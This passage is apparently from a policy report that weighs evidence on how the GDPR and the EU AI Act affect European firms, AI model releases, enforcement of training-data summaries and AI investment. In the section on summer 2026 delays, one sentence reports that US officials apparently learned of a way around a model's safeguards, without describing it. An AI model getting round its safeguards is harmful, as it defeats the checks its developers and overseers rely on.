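Critics expected the GDPR to hurt firms like the travel company, which has no customers of its own among the public, but it coped fairly well. However, *Innovation and the GDPR*, a February 2026 review by Martin, of the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, and von Grafenstein, a lawyer in Berlin, notes that this evidence covers one company in one industry and stops at the end of July 2018.

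Firms that already know their customers did better. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a well-known company that had to ask its long-standing customers for consent again. The share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 4.7% let it use their location and only 3.5% let it pass their data to others. New firms usually have to get their data from others, so refusals to share data hurt them most. A small Spanish company told Silicon Continent that its contact database shrank from 300,000 firms to 15,000 on the day the GDPR began to apply. This is one company's recollection, but it fits the pattern.

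### Lost visitors or lost records?

Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, studied 1,084 online firms that use Adobe's software to analyse their traffic. After May 2018, recorded page views and revenue from EU users both fell by 12%. But visitors who refuse tracking disappear from the records even if they buy as much as before. The firms' real losses must therefore be smaller than 12%, though these figures don't show by how much.

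SIEPR estimates that between 0.6% and 11.7% of visitors refused consent, and that firms lost at least 0.4% of their revenue. If 11.7% refused, nearly all of the recorded 12% drop is missing data. If only 0.6% refused, the real loss was, by simple arithmetic, above 11%. The study therefore shows that the GDPR cost these firms money, but not whether the loss was large. Most of the real loss came from people who would have arrived through display adverts and marketing emails, which suggests that marketing had become harder.

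Critics tend to treat the fall in recorded web traffic as a fall in actual traffic. Silicon Continent, for example, lists a 10–15% fall in web traffic and online tracking among the costs to firms, without separating people who stopped visiting from those who still visited but were not recorded.

### Data storage and computing

Demirer and colleagues (2024) used records from a global provider of cloud computing, which rents out storage and processing power, for a working paper on how firms use data. Two years after the GDPR began to apply, European customers stored 26% less data than American ones and used 15% less computing power, relative to the earlier trends. From these gaps, the economists estimated that the GDPR had made data 20% more expensive for European firms. (It is a coincidence that venture capital deals also fell by about 26%.)

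European firms' storage still grew, but more slowly than that of American firms.

Martin and von Grafenstein believe that the GDPR probably does obstruct the use of data, but they reject this study as evidence for it. They have three main objections:

- The estimate of 20% assumes that the GDPR raises the cost of storing data more than the cost of computing with it, but the law covers both.
- Manufacturers had the largest gap, with 40% less storage, while software and service firms had much smaller ones. Manufacturers are unlikely to hold the most personal data.
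- American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while European investment stagnated, which could explain the gap without any privacy law.

The objection about manufacturers is the strongest, because a privacy law should have the largest effect on firms that handle the most personal data. The objection about storage is weaker than it looks, since the GDPR tells firms to keep no more personal data than they need, which affects storage in particular. The AI boom is a plausible rival explanation, but it doesn't fit the pattern perfectly either. Training AI takes a lot of computing power, so the boom should have opened a larger gap in computing than in storage, and the study found the reverse. The cloud figures suggest that European firms fell behind in using data, with the GDPR as one possible cause among several.

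### What German firms invent

The economists Blind, Niebel and Rammer linked the GDPR to fewer radical innovations, using surveys of German firms by ZEW, an economic research institute. According to Martin and von Grafenstein's summary, the GDPR did not reduce total innovation up to 2020, measured by its contribution to sales and cost savings. But sales from products new to the firm but already on the market rose by 1.8%, while sales from products that nobody had sold before fell by 0.9%. Smaller and younger firms accounted for most of the shift.

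Martin and von Grafenstein doubt that this means the GDPR helped firms improve their products by forcing them to tidy up their data. Even firms that complained that the law hampered innovation sold 1.6% more of these improved products. The likely explanation is that many of the "innovations" were old products that firms had changed to comply with the GDPR, and that customers would not pay extra for the change.

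Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the GDPR has a significant negative effect on innovation in Europe. They had expected to find little effect, and their working title was "Much Ado about Little?". Their review is easy to misquote because they also say that more data does not automatically make a firm more innovative, and mention "legions of failed data projects". They make that point only about individual firms, and think that more data may still mean more innovation across a whole economy.

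The evidence on AI is thin. After 2017, European companies filed 1.5% fewer patents for AI that needs a lot of data and 1.6% more for AI that needs little, and their total AI patents fell by 1.1% after 2018. By contrast, a study of 11 large American financial companies found that those with more business in Europe later invested more in AI, perhaps because the GDPR had made them put their data in order. These companies are a poor guide to how the GDPR affects a German machine maker.

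Medical researchers complain the most, although nobody has measured the damage well. A Scandinavian research group reported spending more time on GDPR compliance than on research during a three-year project. Martin and von Grafenstein found serious flaws, including no allowance for the pandemic, in a study that concluded the GDPR had driven clinical trials out of Europe.

The GDPR created demand for software that helps companies manage consent and keep track of personal data. European start-ups in privacy and security attracted more investment after the regulation, but American firms now dominate the market for this software.

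### Who has reviewed the evidence

Two other reviews reach different conclusions, and each comes from an organisation with an interest in the outcome.

CNIL, the French data protection authority, enforces the GDPR in France. In *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper for an academic event, it argues that the law's costs may be smaller than industry sometimes claims and that researchers have neglected its benefits.

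Decarolis and Firullo (2025), in *Unlocking growth*, found progress in legal protection, but at "a significant and uneven economic cost". Decarolis is an economics professor at Bocconi University, and Firullo is a doctoral student at Cornell. They published the review with the law firm Clifford Chance, which wrote the legal overview. Amazon paid for the review, which discloses the funding and states that its conclusions are the authors' own. Amazon (2025) then promoted it as a new study on a page that does not mention the funding. CNIL had fined Amazon €35 million over its cookies in December 2020.

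The regulator CNIL and Amazon both misquote the research on profits, each in its own favour. Amazon's page cites an 8% fall in profits and a 2% fall in sales, which come from a superseded draft. CNIL cites the later figure of 2.1% as the loss to technology firms in the EU, although it comes from a sample of firms outside Europe.

CNIL also argues that high compliance costs and weak enforcement cannot both exist in the same country. Decarolis and Firullo's interviews with people in industry suggest that they can. The largest continuing expense was working out what the law means, and a careful firm bears that expense even if no regulator ever contacts it. Many small firms did not comply. This weakens the simple argument that fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, because firms that don't comply have lower costs than those that do. But a small firm that wants to sell to hospitals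 or banks can rarely avoid complying, since its customers will ask about it.

### Problems that affect most of the studies

The studies cover a short period. Most of the website data end within seven months of May 2018, and the cloud and innovation data end around 2020.

| Study | Data after the GDPR began to apply |
|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues, travel sites | About 2 months |
| Peukert and colleagues, websites' suppliers | 6 months |
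| Johnson and colleagues, websites' suppliers | About 6 months |
| Goldberg and colleagues, page views and revenue | About 7 months at most |
| Demirer and colleagues, cloud use | 2 years |
| Blind, Niebel and Rammer, German firms | About 2 years |

Enforcement was weak during those months. According to Johnson and colleagues, regulators did not fine anyone in the website technology industry until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. Many sites loaded cookies before visitors had consented. SIEPR reports that sites in countries with a reputation for lax regulators brought their suppliers back sooner. The rebound in late 2018 may therefore mean that websites had adapted to the GDPR, or that they had stopped obeying it. Stricter enforcement would probably have increased both the gain in privacy and the cost to firms.

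The maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, so a foreign website with a few European visitors risks a large fine for the little income they bring in. Johnson and colleagues found that such sites cut more suppliers than sites with mainly European visitors, so the law changed some American firms' behaviour more than European firms'.

The GDPR may also have affected sites outside Europe, which would make them a poor comparison group. Companies sometimes follow EU rules where they need not, often because running one version of a product is cheaper than running two. Legal scholars call this the "Brussels effect". Sites with neither an owner nor an audience in Europe cut their outside domains by 2.2%. Using those sites as the comparison group would have lowered Peukert and colleagues' estimate of the drop at purely European sites from 7.6% to 5.4%. The 5.4% figure would be too low if the GDPR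 caused the whole drop abroad, but more accurate if something else caused it. Peukert and colleagues instead compared each group with its own past, which they acknowledge makes it hard to prove cause and effect.

Researchers also find it difficult to separate the GDPR's effects from those of simultaneous changes. CNIL raises this doubt about the study of disappearing apps, and Martin and von Grafenstein add that Apple's store saw no comparable loss of apps. Similarly, Decarolis and Firullo point out that most rules about cookie banners come from an older law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. That law alone cannot explain a sudden change in May 2018, but the GDPR's much higher fines may have pushed websites to comply with it.

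CNIL's warning about scope is also fair. Many of the studies cover online advertising, which depends on personal data, so applying their results to factories or shops would exaggerate the cost. Nobody has a convincing estimate of the GDPR's effect on the European economy as a whole.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the benefits to the people the law protects. Economists can count lost page views, but privacy has no market price, and a study that counts only firms' losses will find a net loss whatever the law achieves. CNIL cites an estimate, based on what people say they would pay, that more control over their data would be worth £1.1 billion a year to British consumers, or about £16 a person. Such answers are an unreliable basis for a total, because people often say they value privacy and then give it away for very little. Still, the travel data show that a noticeable number of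 people did refuse when refusing became easy.

### Findings that recur

The best-supported finding is that websites cut back on tracking as soon as the GDPR began to apply. The Californian scans, the French scans and the travel company's records all show this. So do counts of third-party cookies on European news sites, which fell from about 87 per site to 32 and then climbed back to 58, according to Martin and von Grafenstein. Much of the cut was temporary, though advertising and cookies stayed somewhat lower than before.

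Two teams using separate data also found that Google gained relative to its competitors, as the tracking monitor WhoTracks.me had reported in 2018. The estimates range from 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points, and nobody has followed the gain beyond 2018. Google already had well over a quarter of the market before the GDPR, so the law did not create its dominance.

Several kinds of data, including data on venture capital, profits and German innovation, suggest that the GDPR hurt young and small firms more. For websites, the two studies of supplier use have conflicting results. Peukert and colleagues found that less popular sites changed the most, whereas Johnson and colleagues, who sampled fairly popular sites, found that those with larger audiences cut their use of suppliers more.

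The studies overlap more in their researchers than in their datasets. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg wrote two of the website studies, and Johnson also wrote the survey of the field that others rely on. That survey concludes that economists have largely, but not universally, found harm to firms.

The studies don't settle whether the harm fades or grows. The rebound on websites and the recovery in profits suggest that it fades, while surveys by the German industry association Bitkom suggest that it grows. In 2019, 14% of companies said that the GDPR had made an innovation project fail or stopped them from trying one, and at least 56% said so in every survey from 2020 to 2024. However, Bitkom campaigns for looser rules, and its members may have learned to blame the GDPR for projects that failed for other reasons. Economists have hardly any data from after 2021 to check this.

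## Has the AI Act itself kept products or investment out of Europe?

Critics of the AI Act often point to AI products that reached Europe late or never arrived. These claims are easier to check than claims of lost investment, because researchers can compare European and American release dates. In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, published such a comparison, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

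### Which models came late

GovAI's researchers recorded whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than its US release, or not at all. They then used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% (about 41) | 7% (about 26) |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Wait for the top-ranked model of the time | 71 days for one model's web app | None |

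The numbers in brackets are calculated from the percentages and add up to 67. GovAI reports 68 cases, so it evidently counted twice any model that reached both markets late.

GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The other three had no clear main cause. Even if all the British cases were among the 56, about 30 of the 56 would be in the EU. Regulation was therefore the main reason for a late or missing release in the EU for between 8% and 11% of all models.

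Most of those cases involved data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video ran into more trouble than text-only models. In the clearest example, Meta held back its new AI models in Europe in June 2024 after requests from the Irish data protection authority that, according to Meta, prevented it from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts (Taylor Wessing, 2024). Meta's assistant reached the EU only in March 2025, and Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) announced a text chat in six languages as the first step.

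The UK has nearly the same data protection law as the EU, yet about 15 fewer releases were late or never arrived there. GovAI attributes the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU, and to European regulators taking longer to explain how the GDPR applies to language models. *AI at Risk in the EU* (2025), a journal article, also blames the way authorities implement data protection law, and proposes a stronger European Data Protection Board, the body that coordinates the national regulators. If that is right, Europe could have avoided some of the delays without changing the GDPR.

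### How reliable the causes are

GovAI calls its judgements about causes tentative. Public information about a late launch is mostly what the company chose to say, and a company would rather blame a regulator than admit it had too few chips. This information could also understate the role of regulation, since lawyers often advise companies to keep quiet about legal doubts.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether the AI Act has delayed a product. In 2024, for example, OpenAI launched Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT, but not in the EU. Some reports blamed the AI Act. Kroet suggested that the GDPR might be the reason, while an OpenAI spokesperson said only that the company was working with European institutions to offer its products. OpenAI announced the European release within weeks, on 22 October. No duty under the AI Act applied until February 2025, so if the Act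 played any part, it was because OpenAI was worried about future rules.

GovAI also has a connection to the AI Act, because one of its researchers was a vice-chair for the Code of Practice on general-purpose models. That is a reason to read its verdict on the Act with some care. But its verdict on the GDPR is unfavourable, so it does not look like an institute that defends EU rules in general.

Some press coverage went further than the study. Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, wrote that data protection rules were "stalling AI adoption" and had left 11% of releases delayed or blocked, but the 11% includes cases with other causes. GovAI also measured release dates, not adoption, and a company that cannot get one model can usually rent another. Even the 71-day wait for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024 affected only the web app. Developers in the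 EU could build on the model from the same day as Americans, so a company like the Kraków chatbot maker would not have had to wait.

The count could miss harm. It covers four large American companies, which can afford lawyers, and leaves out Apple, which has held back more AI features from Europeans than most companies. It also gives minor and important models the same weight, and may count a model as released even if some of its features are missing.

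### What the study can and cannot say about the AI Act

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays. This is unsurprising for most of the period, since providers of new models had duties under the Act in only the last ten of the 96 months in the data. The Commission could not enforce the duties during those ten months, because its powers began on 2 August 2026, two months after the data end. GovAI mentions this limit. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reported the researchers' warning that enforcement could still create barriers.

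The ten months still provide some evidence. If the new duties had been very hard to meet, some companies would probably have launched elsewhere first. But delays became rarer over the years, and in the first five months of 2026 GovAI found no publicly released model that reached the EU or the UK late. GovAI suggests that companies had built up their compliance departments and had more to gain from selling everywhere, and that regulators had resolved some of the doubts about data protection. Most large developers had also signed the Code of Practice by then. However, the AI Office could not enforce the duties until August, so companies could meet them loosely without penalty.

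### The delays of summer 2026

Companies gave reasons other than the AI Act for the prominent delays of the following months. On 8 June, Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant built on Google's models, and announced within hours that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get it. According to TechRound, Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, arguing that EU regulators read the law as requiring it to give AI systems almost unlimited access to people's devices. It gave no date for a European launch. Apple has an interest in this reading because the law obliges it to open its products to competitors.

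Four days later, on 12 June, the United States cut off Europe's access to two of the strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch the models off for every customer to comply. The government cited national security. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which the company considered minor.

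US allies got no exemption. The British government asked for one and was told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July after Washington lifted the controls (Bove, 2026), ending a 19-day interruption.

OpenAI's customers also had to wait for GPT-5.6. The US government asked the company to limit the model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI postponed the general launch by some weeks, to 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

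The 19-day loss of access to Fable 5 was much shorter than the 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus, but it probably did more damage per day, because a company waiting for a new model can keep using its old one. If the Kraków firm had built its chatbots on Fable 5, it would have had to move them to another model overnight. A method like GovAI's would not capture the episode, because Anthropic's American customers lost access at the same moment and Europe was no later than the United States. GovAI nevertheless describes it in its summary and concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. That conclusion is cautious and rests on a single summer, and EU law has interrupted access too. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, acting under the GDPR, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT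 offline in Italy until 28 April.

GovAI lists Mythos, GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as models that their makers gave only to selected organisations in 2026. The EU's institutions wanted to be among those organisations. Earlier in the year, according to IAPP, Anthropic had declined an invitation to discuss the cyber risks of Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because it came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that once its enforcement powers started in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it. On 10 September, less than six weeks after those powers began, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the EU had gained access. The timing does not prove that the AI Act was the reason, but in this case the law gave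 Europe leverage and was not the obstacle to access.

### Four months of enforcement

Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Before then, only a company could decide to keep a model out of Europe because of the Act's rules on models.

The clearest early evidence of how companies are responding to the Act concerns one of its lightest duties, publishing a summary of the content used to train a model. Companies had put this off for a year. Open Future, a European think tank, suggested in its commentary *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that providers were delaying until enforcement began, each waiting for a competitor to publish the first complete summary.

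Many then published at the deadline. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a count by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found 39 summaries by 7 August and judged that about 20 more were due. If the lab is right, a third of the required documents were missing. It gave those it read an average grade of C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness:

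- Most providers wrote that they used Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, without naming the version, so nobody can check which pages went into the model.
- No provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the official template asks for them.
- Google published a single document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published a separate one for each model.
- OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol.
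- Among Chinese developers, the lab found a summary only from MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent.

The lab applies a strict standard, and it acknowledges that OpenAI might not need a second summary if Sol is only a version of Luna. The lab made its count in the first week, so some of the missing summaries may have appeared since.

Companies that found the duty awkward evidently chose to publish a thin summary or none at all rather than leave the market. This is reassuring for European customers, who keep the models, but less so for authors who want to know whether a company trained on their work. Companies will face a serious choice between complying and leaving only when the AI Office rejects a summary or imposes a fine, which has not happened yet.

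Copyright could become a bigger obstacle than the summaries. Markeviciute notes that the EU is reviewing its copyright directive and the AI Act's copyright provisions, and warns that applying them rigidly could make the most advanced models harder to get in Europe.

### No study of investment yet

No published study seems to isolate the AI Act's effect on investment or start-ups, either by difference-in-differences or by an event study, which tracks deals or share prices around an announcement. A working paper may be circulating, but critics who want a number still cite studies of the GDPR, which suggests they have none for the AI Act.

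Such a study is difficult because the AI Act, unlike the GDPR, has no single start date. Investors could have reacted when the Commission proposed it in April 2021, when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, when it entered into force, or when the EU postponed the high-risk duties. In 2022, some were already planning to avoid high-risk start-ups. ChatGPT also came out between the proposal and the deal, and set off an investment boom centred on the United States. In a simple comparison with American start-ups, much of the boom's effect would look like an effect of the law.

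Total investment is also a poor measure of the Act's effect, because a few very large deals dominate it. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) estimates that "mega-deals" make up about 73% of global AI investment by value. If the same held in Europe, a law that stopped a quarter of the smaller deals would reduce the total by only about 7%, and one more mega-deal could hide the loss. In the same paper's data, IT infrastructure took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but a single entry accounts for most of that. For the EU's 27 members alone, the share is only 28%, so it is worth checking which deals a total for "Europe" includes.

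Counting deals avoids this problem, but the numbers are small. The appliedAI Institute found 142 German start-ups with a high-risk product. If each raised money once every two years, there would be about 71 deals a year. A number that small varies so much by chance that a one-year fall of less than about a third would not stand out. To detect a smaller fall, economists would need data from the whole EU or from several years.

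The postponement may give researchers a better way to measure the Act's effect. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, now start eight months before those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. During those months, the duties will apply to only one of these two groups of European high-risk start-ups, so researchers could compare the groups without using American companies. Investors who anticipate the duties will reduce the difference between the groups but probably not eliminate it, since most of the fall in deals after the GDPR came when the law began to apply, not when the EU adopted it.

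### Do the GDPR findings carry over?

Until such studies exist, the GDPR is the nearest precedent, and some of its effects are much more likely to recur than others.

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies it binds | Almost all, since even a staff file is personal data | Heavy duties for about a quarter of German AI start-ups, light or none for the rest |
| What it mainly does | Limits the collection and use of data | Requires tests, documents and human oversight |
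| Start | All at once in May 2018 | In stages from February 2025 to August 2028 |
| How firms learn what is enough | Rulings by regulators and courts | Harmonised standards, once they are ready |
| Maximum fine for the Lisbon start-up | €20 million | €60,000, or €140,000 for a banned practice |

The widely quoted 26% fall in venture deals is the finding that transfers least well to the AI Act. High-risk start-ups make up 25.4% of the German sample. If they raise money as often as other AI companies, the Act would have to stop every investment in them, and a few in other companies, to cut deals among all AI start-ups by 26%. A more plausible guess is that the Act reduces deals only for high-risk start-ups, and by about 31%, as the GDPR did for data-heavy ventures. Deals among all AI start-ups would then fall by about 8%. The fall could be larger if investors also avoid companies that the law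 barely affects, as some German customers already have.

Several other GDPR results depend on the law's restrictions on data. Websites dropped trackers because tracking needs personal data, and cloud customers stored less data, possibly for the same reason. The AI Act does little to restrict data. There is also little reason to expect apps to disappear in large numbers, as they did after the GDPR, because that law imposed duties on every developer who kept user data, while most apps that include AI will have no specific duties under the AI Act.

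The GDPR evidence on fixed costs applies well to the high-risk group under the AI Act, whose burden may be worse. Profits at technology firms exposed to the GDPR seem to have recovered by 2019, which suggests that much of the expense was one-time, but a quality management system needs maintenance every year while the product is on sale.

The AI Act may also lead customers to move to large suppliers, as websites did. Websites dropped small suppliers because they feared liability. That fear should be weaker under the AI Act, which puts most duties on the provider, but some customers are already wary of small AI vendors.

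Legal uncertainty is harder to judge. Eight years after the GDPR began to apply, the EU is still debating whether companies may train AI on personal data without consent. The AI Act's harmonised standards could remove much of the uncertainty about the Act sooner, if they come out before the duties start in December 2027. Otherwise, investors may hold back then, as they did when the GDPR began to apply in May 2018.

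The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Omnibus only bought time, and that its changes are "more cosmetic than real" because the excessive demands on high-risk systems remain. This is correct for most of the requirements, though the simplified quality management system for small firms could be a real saving.

A company that moves abroad is still subject to both laws if it sells in the EU, and CEPS (2026) makes the same point about the strictest model rules. The Lisbon start-up could escape the two laws only by giving up its European customers, who are probably its only customers.

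A foreign firm can leave the European market at much lower cost. Take a Californian start-up that also makes recruitment software and has a turnover of €2 million, 5% of it from Europe. Its European sales are worth €100,000 a year, and maintaining a quality management system would cost about €71,400. Unless it expected to grow quickly in Europe, it would do better to stop selling there. Some foreign websites with few European visitors seem to have made a similar calculation under the GDPR. The first products that the AI Act keeps out of Europe may therefore come from small, little-known companies. The Lisbon start-up would lose a competitor and the manufacturer near Stuttgart would have less software to choose from, but neither effect would show up in a count of releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

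## How much of Europe's lag in AI do founders and investors blame on regulation?

Most investors think the EU is a worse place than the United States to develop AI, and regulation is one of several reasons they give. The best recent evidence is EIF (2026), a survey by the European Investment Fund, an EU body that helps small and medium-sized companies get finance. Between 16 and 30 June 2026, 538 venture capital and private equity fund managers compared conditions in the two places.

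| Condition | Much worse in the EU | Somewhat worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to capital | 45% | 42% | 87% |
| Exits (selling a company or listing it on a stock market) | 40% | 44% | 84% |
| Scaling up | 38% | 45% | 83% |
| Regulation | 41% | 35% | 76% |
| Computing power and infrastructure | 26% | 44% | 70% |
| Talent | 10% | 38% | 48% |

Regulation ranks fourth by the total but second by the share of managers who think the EU is much worse. Opinions on it are also more divided. Ten percent of the managers think the EU's rules are better than American ones, a larger share than for any other condition except talent.

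The question is about where conditions are worse, not how much each one matters. The Kraków chatbot maker has more AI rules to follow than an American competitor that sells only at home, so an investor could fairly tick "worse", even though compliance probably costs the Kraków firm less than 0.1% of its turnover.

Another question in the same survey comes closer to measuring importance. The managers ranked six concerns about AI as an investment.

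| Concern | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|
| A few global winners take most of the returns | 47% | 85% |
| European companies depend on American platforms | 17% | 68% |
| Europe innovates, but its investors capture little of the value | 15% | 64% |
| Good technology earns too little | 10% | 40% |
| Rules are unclear, changing and fragmented | 8% | 28% |
| Skilled people are scarce | 4% | 17% |

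About 44% of the managers ranked regulation last, but the list left out access to capital and exits, and the survey covered investors' worries, which differ from founders'. The timing may also have made regulation seem like less of a problem. The European Parliament approved postponing the high-risk duties on the day the survey opened, and EU governments did the same the day before it closed.

The managers' answers also suggest that regulation could matter more than its rank implies. They see Europe's advantage in using AI in existing industries (29%) and in AI applications (21%), and rarely in large general-purpose models (4%). In written answers they often mentioned healthcare, robotics and industry. The AI Act treats AI in medical devices as one of its main high-risk groups, so some of its heaviest duties fall where these investors think Europe is strongest.

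Their view of capital is harder to interpret. Although 87% rate access to capital as worse than in the United States, only 25–30% think AI companies at any given stage have too little finance, and at the venture stages more of them see too much money than too little. Both can be true if Europe has enough money for the companies that investors want to fund, but America has far more. Fund managers also compete for the best companies, so they can see too much money where a founder they turned down sees too little.

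### The barriers that founders name

Founders complain about regulation more directly. Almost 70% of them find Europe's regulatory environment too restrictive and 18% find it supportive, according to *State of European Tech 2025* (2025), a yearly report by the London venture capital firm Atomico. Kroet reported that about 2,500 people in technology answered the survey.

The same survey asked people to choose the three biggest barriers to starting or growing a technology company in Europe. Leaving out policymakers, the respondents chose these most often, in order:

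1. market fragmentation
2. taxation
3. access to capital markets
4. employment and labour law
5. data and AI regulation.

Respondents could choose from 14 barriers. Press coverage such as Startups Magazine's *Europe is at a crossroads* lists fragmentation, capital markets and labour law as the top barriers but omits taxation, which ranked above two of them. The fifth item combines the GDPR, the AI Act and every other law on data, so the AI Act's own share must be smaller than the item's total.

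The two results are consistent if "regulation" includes more than digital law. Tax and employment rules are regulation too, and market fragmentation consists largely of differences between national rules. National governments make most of these laws. A founder in Lisbon who finds the rules too restrictive may be thinking of the cost of dismissing an employee in Portugal or the tax on share options, rather than the AI Act. The 70% figure is therefore poor evidence against the Act, though critics can still argue that a law ranked fifth out of 14 matters to many people.

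Policymakers who took part also put fragmentation and capital markets first, but they were less keen to reform tax and labour law. This may help explain why the EU has concentrated on simplifying its own digital laws, which it can change without asking 27 member states to rewrite their tax codes.

Survey results on regulation vary with the question. When Atomico asked venture investors which single change would most improve exits, better regulation came third, behind more funding and more acquisitions. When it asked founders and staff what would help them sell to large companies and governments, the most popular answer was faster decisions, and only 12% chose standard requirements for suppliers. The second result is weak evidence about the AI Act because the question did not offer lighter regulation as an answer. Tiplu, the hospital software company, had met buyers who demanded compliance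 with every present and future law.

Atomico has a financial interest in its report's recommendations, because it raises money from the pension funds and other institutions that it wants to invest more in venture capital. The report's sponsors include Amazon's cloud business and the law firm Orrick.

### Does a funding boom prove the rules are harmless?

European start-ups are raising much more money than they did a year ago. Atomico's 2025 report projected that investment in them would be $44 billion that year. Its next report put investment at $81 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026). In October, *AI startups drive Europe’s best funding quarter in four years* (Dina, 2026) reported a similar recovery, using figures from the data company Crunchbase.

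Defenders of the AI Act could cite these totals, but they don't prove that it does no harm, because nobody can observe a Europe without the Act. The investor Pär-Jörgen Pärson (2026) puts European AI funding at a record $21.8 billion in 2025, up 58% in a year, which implies about $13.8 billion in 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that funding would have risen by 80% without the Act. Europe would then have raised $24.8 billion, so the Act would have cost it $3 billion, about an eighth of that amount, even in a record year. If funding would have risen by 58% anyway, the Act cost Europe no funding.

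The totals also vary with the method. Atomico estimated European AI funding for 2025 at $14 billion, about a third less than Pärson did. Both estimates cover Europe, not just the EU, so they may include companies in countries without the Act. Four of the 12 well-funded AI companies in Atomico's 2025 report are in London, and those four had raised about 39% of the 12 companies' total.

A few large deals make up most of the boom. European start-ups raised €21.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, of which AI companies took 61.3% and deals above €25 million made up 79.2%, according to PitchBook's *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (Rajan and Allaway, 2026). That left about €4.6 billion for all the smaller deals, the kind a company like the Lisbon start-up would seek. *European Founder Report 2026* (Klink, 2026) describes larger rounds for the leading companies and a funding crisis for young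 ones. Klink is a partner at Antler, which invests in very young companies. The EIF's fund managers saw no general shortage of funding at that stage for companies that use AI, so the crisis may mostly affect start-ups in other fields.

America's lead does not prove that European rules do harm, either. Atomico expected American AI companies to raise $146 billion in 2025, more than ten times its figure for Europe. Without the two American companies that received $63 billion of investment that year, the ratio is still about six to one. But China's private investment in AI was also less than a tenth of America's, and China has no AI Act. It does have strict AI rules of its own, and its state funds many of its technology companies. American investors' enthusiasm for a handful of AI laboratories evidently explains much of the gap, and changing European law would not by itself create similar enthusiasm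 in Europe.

### What is the main cause?

In the most influential account of Europe's weakness in technology, a September 2024 report on EU competitiveness, Mario Draghi blames regulation along with several other things. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, wrote the report at the Commission's request. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He warned that the GDPR and the AI Act could overlap and contradict each other, and criticised the Act's computing threshold for general-purpose models. But he also called for an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year and argued that national barriers keep young companies too small.

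A year later, Draghi called for a pause on the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. The EU has since postponed them, but it has carried out little of his broader programme. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI*, the EU had implemented 11% of the nearly 400 recommendations in Draghi's report.

The German business scholar Philipp Meissner argues that the Act has not made Europe stronger in AI. This is a more modest claim than saying the Act has made Europe weaker, and it is hard to dispute. The law's supporters expected people to use more AI if they could trust it, and no study shows that this has happened because of the Act. However, there has been little time for either the promised trust or the feared damage to appear.

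The investor Nick Clegg blames both the Act and Europe's fragmented capital markets. The two complaints are related, because compliance takes a larger share of a start-up's money when it has raised less. If the Lisbon start-up raised €500,000, maintaining a quality management system for a year would use up 14% of it. An American competitor that had raised €5 million would spend 1.4% on the same work.

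Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", argues that Europe need not choose between regulating technology and producing it. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she attributes Europe's lag in technology to the lack of a real digital single market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws that discourage risk-taking, and a failure to attract enough skilled migrants.

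History supports Bradford up to a point. Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets before the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, so that law cannot have caused Europe's absence from the first generation of internet giants. But the race to build large AI models started after the GDPR began to apply, so the law could still have widened Europe's lag in AI.

Atomico's respondents agree with Bradford about fragmentation and capital, but they ranked visa procedures eighth and bankruptcy laws thirteenth. The low rank of bankruptcy laws is weak evidence that they matter little, because a survey of founders would not include people whom those laws deterred from starting a company.

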